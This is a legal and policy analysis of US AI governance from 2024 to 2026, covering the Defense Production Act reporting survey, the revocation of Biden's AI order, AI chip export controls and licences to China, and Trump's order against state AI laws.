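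The objection that there was no emergency is probably the weakest. The part of section 705 that BIS relied on requires that the information be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, and does not mention an emergency. Chilson, who raised this objection, acknowledged that the government most often uses the section for routine assessments of industry.

Chilson had a better argument about purpose. The Act exists to ensure the country can produce what it needs for defense, and its power to collect information serves that goal. Chilson argued that Biden was not trying to increase AI production, for the military or anyone else, and that new burdens on the largest models would if anything discourage it. In his view, the government was using a procurement law to demand confidential documents from companies that might have no federal contracts, and to impose quality controls on ordinary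 commercial products.

BIS wrote in the proposed rule that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building these models, whether the models were reliable enough for settings where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. If the government found problems, it might have to fund more or safer development.

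That explains the questions about training plans, clusters and security fairly well. It is a less natural explanation for the questions about whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon or could copy itself, although BIS said such results would show where the defense industry had to invest in countermeasures. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, had given a different reason in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024), saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". He added that companies needed to "meet that bar", though the order set no such standard. A company suing over the survey would surely have quoted him, much as the service members quoted Trump's posts.

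Chilson's remaining objection was constitutional. He said that Congress was considering dozens of AI bills and that a president may not regulate in its place while it deliberates. But pending bills do not cancel a power that Congress has already granted. If section 705 covers these reports, Biden was acting with congressional authorization, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought a president's power was strongest. If it doesn't, Biden was relying on his own authority, as Truman had, to try to create a duty for private companies. The dispute therefore depends on how section 705 is read, and after June 2024 a judge would have read it without deferring to the agency.

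No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. The companies most likely to receive the survey had little reason to sue, since several had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. Chilson had no legal objection to much of the rest of the order. He thought its legal basis was strongest where Biden told agencies how to manage their own use of AI.

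### How much of the order agencies carried out

In January 2024, the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days. On the order's first anniversary, it reported in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that they had completed more than one hundred tasks, all on schedule.

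Researchers at Stanford checked the earlier claims one requirement at a time, using the method explained in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). They marked a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting. They marked it as in progress if the work was partial, ambiguous or inherently ongoing, and as not verifiably implemented if they found no conclusive evidence. Of the 21 requirements due within 90 days that the White House called complete, they confirmed 11, rated eight as in progress and could not verify two. By the 180-day mark, they could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

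An agency with a low score here may still have done the work. For instance, the researchers found nothing outside the fact sheet about a working group that the Transportation Department was supposed to have set up, but the group may well have existed. In other cases secrecy was reasonable, as with assessments of how AI might expose power grids or water systems to attack.

The White House's and Stanford HAI's ratings could differ widely, as they did for the reporting duty. Stanford's spreadsheet lists the White House's rating as "implemented" as of January 29, 2024, three days after the survey went out. Stanford rated the duty "in progress" because Commerce had not named the companies and would have to keep collecting and evaluating their answers. Stanford's rating looks right, since BIS was still only proposing a system for regular reports eight months later.

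The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had better access, reading internal documents and interviewing officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. But GAO had picked management and hiring requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables, which are the easiest kind to finish. It also counted requirements that were completed late, such as a framework for approving new technologies for government cloud systems, which the General Services Administration finalized only on June 27.

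Nobody outside the government checked the anniversary claim in the same way. Stanford last updated its ratings in June 2024, and GAO had looked at only a small part of the order. The evidence still suggests that agencies took Biden's order more seriously than earlier ones on AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies had filed the plans for managing AI that the budget office required in a memorandum accompanying the order. Only 12 percent of agencies had published comparable plans under an order from Trump's first term, though that figure covers a different group. The new plans varied in quality, and of 42 agencies that filed one, nine described how they were putting safeguards on generative AI into practice.

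### The revocation and the review that followed

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was item (ggg), the 59th on the list.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to the notes to the U.S. Code, the list of January 20 had already revoked Executive Order 14110, but people sometimes credit the later order. The law firm summary Maynard Nexsen's *White House Unveils Executive Order Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does so too. The mistake is understandable, because Trump wrote in the opening section of the later order that it "revokes certain existing AI policies".

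Revoking an order cancels the president's instruction, but it does not undo what officials have done in response. Agencies had already published guidance, signed agreements, hired people and written rules under Biden's order. In the second order, Trump therefore told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might conflict with his new policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so.

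Agency heads usually could not repeal a regulation immediately, because they first had to propose the repeal and take public comment. Trump told them to grant every exemption the existing rule allowed until they could finish the repeal. He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### What ended, what changed and what continued

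The reporting duty ended with the order, because Commerce no longer had an instruction to collect the reports and, without a final BIS rule, the companies had no standing obligation to send them. However, the power behind the survey came from the Defense Production Act, not from Biden's order. According to Lawfare, Congress had most recently extended the Act through September 2026. As long as the Act's information power remains in force, a president can tell Commerce to send a similar survey, and critics can make the same objections.

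Trump's closest equivalent, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is voluntary. It tells agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but Trump stated that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for new models. He also replaced Biden's public numerical threshold, which was crude but which any developer could check, with a classified one. The National Security Agency decides which models count by testing their hacking abilities, and the law firm Linklaters (2026) points out that developers may not know where the threshold is until the agency has ruled on their model.

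Several of the order's products survived in new versions. GAO reported in 2025 that the budget office had replaced its two memoranda with new ones on using and buying AI. Biden's science office had also written a framework that used federal research funding to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 Trump told the same office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

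Other work continued because the new administration wanted it or because it rested on separate authority. The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 under Biden's order, and more than 150 research teams had received access by that October. Trump's July 2025 action plan renewed the federal commitment to the resource, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, although the plan as a whole had few deadlines and little funding.

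Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to fulfill one of the order's tasks. The memorandum was a separate presidential directive, so it did not lapse with the order, but on January 20 Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda. Two regulations that the White House had counted among its achievements were better protected, because they rest on statutes and revoking the order did not repeal them. One is a health department rule on the transparency of predictive software in medical records systems, and the other covers algorithms that estimate home values.

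The AI Safety Institute continued its work under a new name. Biden's order does not mention the institute. The Commerce Department announced it two days after he signed the order, as a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would help carry out the order's testing and standards tasks. By October 2024 it had a consortium of about 280 members and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had tested a new model before release. Because the department had created the institute itself, using powers NIST already had, the revocation did not abolish it.

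In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented it as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on foreign AI systems and national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the old institute had also studied those risks and its agreements had been voluntary too. CAISI was still testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic that September, and it remains the department's AI testing body. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to change the institute's name and mission, and his predecessor had not needed one to create it.

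## AI chip exports: policy announced by post and press release

Controls on AI chip exports have a firmer legal basis than Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, which depended on a disputed reading of a 1950 statute. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress gave the executive branch explicit power over exports and exempted the use of that power from most of the procedures that slow down other agencies. An administration can therefore change chip policy lawfully within days. The second Trump administration still often announced changes in posts and press releases and published the legal documents weeks or months later, if at all.

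### How export controls work

ECRA lets the government list sensitive goods, software and technology and require a license to export them. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that sent Biden's survey to AI developers, writes the regulations and decides on licenses with other departments. Its rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a trader in Singapore may need an American license to resell one. Anyone who willfully exports without a required license can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal, even for honest mistakes.

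Companies can still export a product that requires a license if BIS approves their application, which it reviews under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse but may make exceptions. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each sale with no default answer. BIS has to publish a rule to change the general requirement or the review policy, but it can approve more applications without telling the public, since ECRA generally keeps license applications confidential.

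BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the regulations require a license from any exporter whom BIS has informed of a risk that the goods will reach a forbidden user or use. In August 2022 the Biden administration sent Nvidia such a letter, which barred it from selling its best AI chips to China without a license. The public learned about the letter from Nvidia's securities filing, and BIS issued a general rule about six weeks later.

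The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from notice and comment and, apart from some penalty proceedings, from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. There is a good reason to skip notice and comment, since Chinese buyers could stockpile chips during a two-month comment period. But the exemption from judicial review means that a company cannot ask a court to set aside a chip rule as arbitrary, which is how companies usually challenge regulations.

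In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that ECRA barred a Chinese textile maker's APA claims against Commerce, which had restricted the company's American purchases over alleged forced labor. The company could still argue that Commerce had acted ultra vires, but it had to show that officials had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and the judges thought it unlikely to succeed. Constitutional claims also survive ECRA's exemption, which matters for the revenue shares that Trump later announced.

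### The AI Diffusion Rule and its eighteen months in limbo

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) summarizes the rule as dividing the world into three tiers. A small group of close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. More than 120 countries in between received national ceilings on computing power, typically equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. BIS also controlled exports of model weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

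This was an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments. It took effect on January 13, but companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, according to JD Supra (2025).

On May 13, two days before that deadline, Commerce issued a press release headlined "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule". In the text, Commerce said only that BIS would not enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal rescission and a replacement later. Until it did, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

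In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, found that the planned rescission was only a plan, so there was nothing yet to submit. It found that the decision not to enforce was a rule, because BIS had told its staff to stop applying the Diffusion Rule to anyone, which suspended the rule's licensing and reporting duties. As the law firm Pillsbury notes, Commerce had made its argument harder by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

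GAO, like the judges in the pesticide case, considered a press release's effect rather than its label. Its conclusion had much smaller consequences, because GAO advises Congress and cannot void an agency's decision. The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing compliance with the Act. Congress could have voted to disapprove the press release, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

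BIS could have formally suspended the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without taking comments, as it did with another rule later that year. In September, it published a rule extending its trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Less than two weeks after Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on a trade truce, BIS suspended that rule for one year from November 10 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It may have hesitated to do the same with the Diffusion Rule because the Biden rule had also rewritten older controls, some of which the new administration wanted to keep, and someone would have had to decide which ones.

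### What a company may do under a rule that nobody enforces

When officials announce that they will not enforce a rule, they are making a promise about their own conduct, but breaking the rule is still unlawful. A company that sold chips in June 2025 without a license required by the Diffusion Rule still broke the rule. Conduct that violates a statute likewise remains unlawful when a president declines to enforce it, as with TikTok.

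After GAO's decision, Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so it could pursue a June 2025 sale until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. The firm also warned about General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, service or otherwise deal with an item they know was exported illegally. One unlicensed sale could therefore also expose the bank, the data center operator and the repair contractor to liability.

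A company in that position would argue that it had relied on the government's announcement, which is a fairly strong defense. Courts have sometimes refused to let the government punish people for doing what officials had told them was legal. But Commerce had said only that it would not act against these sales, not that they were legal. It is uncertain how much that difference would matter in a criminal trial, and a company would prefer not to take the risk.

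The larger danger turned out to be confusion about what BIS had stopped enforcing. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer's data center was in another country, such as Malaysia. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS moved most of this duty into a new worldwide license requirement, which it then stopped enforcing. This left it unclear whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older duty.

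BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. It said the older license requirement had applied throughout, because it predated the Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy covered only the requirements that rule had added. BIS also said that genuine data center operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, took this as a sign that American firms had made illicit sales in the meantime. FDD (2026) blamed Commerce for partly suspending its own controls on Chinese firms when it canceled enforcement.

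BIS's reading is reasonable, since it had spoken in 2025 of not enforcing the rule's new requirements. But an exporter could not have reached that reading from the regulations alone, because the same paragraph contained both the old duty and the new one. A published rescission would have had to separate them.

BIS issued that rescission on November 19, 2026, in another interim final rule. It removed the country ceilings and the control on model weights but kept a few parts of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also restored the earlier license requirements for China and certain other countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. It exempted sales to American companies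 operating in those five countries.

The new rule also closed a gap that BIS had created informally. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that gives such companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200s. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license. BIS also made statements about the legality of past rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls them contestable, so some questions about those rentals remain unsettled.

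The rule bound exporters immediately, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS still had to issue the rule for it to have legal force.

### Nvidia's sales to China, step by step

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay below the limits BIS set in 2023. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power by BIS's measure, and exporters already needed a license to send it to China. Trump changed his policy on both chips within a year. The table separates the announcements from the legal acts.

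| Date | What happened | Did it change the law? |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell the H20 to China | Yes, for Nvidia |
| July 14, 2025 | Nvidia announces that officials have promised it H20 licenses | No |
| August 2025 | BIS grants the first H20 licenses | Only for the sales they cover |
| August 11, 2025 | Trump confirms that the government will take 15% of the revenue | No |
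| December 8, 2025 | Trump posts that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States | No |
| January 14, 2026 | Trump signs a proclamation putting a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from the next day | Yes, for importers |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS publishes a rule moving H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review | Yes, for how BIS reviews applications |

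The April notice was perhaps the most expensive of these steps and the least visible, because other exporters could not learn of it from the regulations. Nvidia disclosed it in a securities filing six days later and then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer sell.

The July reversal left the April license requirement in place. Officials had only promised to approve Nvidia's applications, and an applicant cannot enforce such a promise in court. The government issued licenses in August, when it also emerged that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had said they expected 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The arrangement ended up involving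 little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

In the December post, Trump wrote that he had told Xi about the decision and that the Commerce Department was finalizing the details. An exporter that shipped an H200 to Shanghai the next morning without a license would still have committed a crime. But the post changed the likely answer to a license application, because the officials who decide on licenses now knew what the president wanted.

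BIS put the policy into legal form five weeks later, in a final rule in the Federal Register (2026). It covers chips up to a stated limit on processing power and memory speed, with the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- Chinese orders will not delay any order from an American customer
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States
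- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, if only by sampling, before it leaves

BIS may refuse an application even if the exporter meets the conditions. The agency expected about a hundred more applications a year. It cited ECRA as its authority both to issue the rule and to do so without taking comments.

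BIS did not mention a revenue share or a tariff when it explained the rule. But it offered the easier review only for chips exported from the United States, and kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. To use the new policy, Nvidia has to bring them into the United States and have them tested there, and importing them triggers the tariff that Trump had proclaimed a day earlier.

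### May the government take a share?

The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read it strictly. *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) concerned a harbor maintenance charge that exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value. The government argued that the charge was a user fee, but the Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a harbor. After the ruling, exporters no longer had to pay it.

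The 15 percent share looks harder to defend than the harbor charge because it would have risen with Nvidia's sales and had no connection to BIS's cost of processing an application. A second obstacle is ECRA, which provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The government could reply that the payment came after the sale and was charged on revenue, not for the application, but that distinction is weak if BIS would have refused the license without the payment.

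In August 2025 the administration had no developed legal defense of the arrangement. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Nvidia could not sell an H20 in China without the government's permission, and a payment in return for permission is hard to tell from a tax, though defenders could call it voluntary because the companies had agreed to it. The arrangement's stronger protection was that Nvidia and AMD, the obvious plaintiffs, both stood to earn far more from the licenses than they would pay.

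The tariff gave the government a much better argument. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security, and presidents have long used it to impose duties. The government can argue that a duty on goods coming in from Taiwan is a tax on imports, whatever the owner does with them afterwards. The duty is also not a license fee, because customs officers collect it from the importer under a different statute.

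A challenger would answer that the chips are imported only to be exported again. Trump had announced the same 25 percent as the price of selling to China before there was any tariff, and BIS then made a stop in the United States a condition of easier review. Trump's proclamation exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, which leaves chips bound for China as a main target. A judge who put substance over form, as the Court did with the harbor charge, might still see a tax on exports. The government would probably win, because Congress did authorize duties on imports and these chips are imported. But an import duty could bring the Treasury less than 25 percent of the sale price, because customs officers charge it on a chip's declared value at import, which need not match what the Chinese customer pays.

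There is also a policy objection, which changing the legal form would not answer. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce any danger that an H200 in a Chinese data center poses to the United States, and if the chip poses no danger there, it is hard to see why Nvidia should need the government's permission to sell it.

### Licenses granted and chips shipped

Outsiders knew little about how BIS applied the new policy until November 19, 2026, when Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to release license records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

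EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. If the December date is right, BIS approved some sales while its published policy was still to presume denial. That would have been lawful, because a presumption allows exceptions, but it suggests officials were following the president's decision before writing it into the regulations. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

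Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD received similar allowances for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, along with two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

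The tables Mast released, dated May 11, 2026, list these transactions as "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, Kessler told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also limiting the trade by requiring import licenses. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

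Sales then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. By the time she spoke, Nvidia had stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports, and it left further licensed sales out of its forecast.

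## The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 8, 2025, the day he announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, Trump also posted about state AI laws. He promised "a ONE RULE Executive Order this week" and complained that companies had to get "50 Approvals", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). MLex's *Trump says 'one rule' AI order targeting states is imminent* (2025) summarizes the same post, in which he wrote that the country needed "One Rulebook". At the signing on December 11, he told reporters that he wanted "one central source of approval", according to The Vibes' *Trump seeks single national standard for AI with new executive order* (2025).

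Executive Order 14365 contains no rulebook and no approval process. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. Until then, officials were to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" of the states. The order gave companies no instructions and set aside no state law. The complaint about 50 approvals was also a poor description of the laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, the best known of them at the time, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model.

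### Why an order cannot displace state law

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties are the supreme law of the land. When one of them displaces a state law, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts also find preemption if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. An agency rule can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

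An executive order could displace a state law only if it rested on authority of this kind, and Trump named no statute that lets a president set aside state AI laws. His position was much like George W. Bush's in *Medellín*, where a presidential memorandum could not bind the Texas courts. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) wrote that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws", and noted that it does not purport to. The order gave developers no defense for ignoring SB 53, which took effect three weeks later.

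But Trump could tell federal officials to use their own powers against state laws, and he did.

| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny certain broadband funds to states with laws on the list | March 11, 2026 |
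| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state ones | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | None |

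### Suing the states

The Attorney General did not need new powers to carry out the first instruction, because the federal government can already ask a court to block a state law it considers unconstitutional or preempted. The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated January 9, one day before the deadline, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

In the order, Trump suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Pork producers relied on it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to challenge a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised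 in other states. The Supreme Court sided with California. The law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, and the justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically suspect because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

State AI laws generally treat local and outside developers alike too, so opponents prefer to cite an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state. The Court ruled against Arizona and said that even an evenhanded law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act would fail this test because they were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replied that New York's legislature had made the opposite judgment and that no federal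 court was likely to overrule it. He is probably right, but the argument still has some chance because six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep some form of the balancing test.

Trump also suggested challenging state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. Very few federal regulations cover AI development, and the administration opposes most such rules, so it has little basis for claiming preemption.

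The Justice Department used a different argument when it went to court. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over SB24-205, the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. The law requires developers and users of AI in fields such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The department joined the suit on April 24. It claimed the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). In its announcement, the department pointed to an exception in the law for algorithms meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

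Jenner & Block's law firm note *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) observes that the Justice Department did not mention the task force in its press statement or effects on other states in its complaint. Leaving out interstate commerce was probably sensible. The equal protection claim looks stronger, since the Supreme Court has been hostile to racial preferences, most clearly in its 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions policy. But a judge who accepted the claim might strike down only the exception and leave the rest of Colorado's law in place. The claim would also be of little use against laws on catastrophic risk, which don't involve race or sex.

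Colorado had revised its law by July, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). It is hard to know how much the federal government influenced the revision. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law but criticized it, and had supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota law banning "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest, which let it give the court its views without joining the case, and cited Trump's order. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the department's main argument, that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts is broader than the one in federal law and would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a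 swimming pool. But a state law can usually go further than a federal one without conflicting with it. The Minnesota law took effect on August 1, and a judge refused xAI's request to block it. The state's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case.

Trump had promised not to seek preemption of state child safety laws, but Bullock noticed that this promise covers only the bill for Congress, not the lawsuits or the funding conditions. The Minnesota filing suggests that he was right to worry. The ban protects both adults and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group cited by Raw Story, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days.

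The task force that sues states is separate from the one the Justice Department formed in November 2026 to coordinate its cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The missing list and the broadband money

A state law would stay fully enforceable even if the Commerce Department put it on its list, because the list is only an evaluation. But other instructions in the order depend on the list. Commerce cannot properly deny broadband money to states without first listing their laws, and the FCC's 90-day period does not begin until Commerce publishes the list.

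Commerce missed its March 11 deadline. It still had not published the list when the Justice Department joined the Colorado suit six weeks later, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Nobody can sue to make Commerce publish it, because Trump's order contains the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights. States have had to guess which laws Commerce will list. A leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name, but the version Trump signed did not. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53.

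Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for leftover federal broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. States expect to have about $21 billion left after paying to build networks, and the statute lets them spend it on related purposes such as broadband mapping and helping people get online.

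Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. A condition must be clear in advance, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. The drinking-age condition met these tests, and Congress had written it into the statute. The broadband law contains no condition about AI, as Representative Doris Matsui of California pointed out at a House hearing in June 2026.

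Trump tried to connect state AI laws to broadband by telling the Commerce Department to describe how a patchwork of such laws threatens broadband projects. This seems to be the weakest part of the plan, because it is hard to see how a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework would stop anyone from laying cable in rural areas. The administration has also lost a similar case. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department had exceeded its statutory power, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions by trying to make states help enforce immigration law as a condition of transportation grants.

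The government would have better procedural defenses in a broadband case. Congress exempted decisions under the broadband program from the APA, and it told courts hearing suits under the program's own statute to overturn decisions only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that these limits do not protect an agency that goes beyond the statute altogether, an argument courts rarely accept. Bullock still gave the states "at least a decent chance".

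No court has had to decide the question, because Commerce put off issuing the condition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, announced on March 6 that it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said at the June hearing that officials had made "no final decision" about the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

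In September NTIA said it would first use some of the money to connect homes and businesses the program had missed. It would explain how states could spend the rest only after it knew the cost. Those steps could take about nine months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). One estimate put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave the administration with much less money to withhold.

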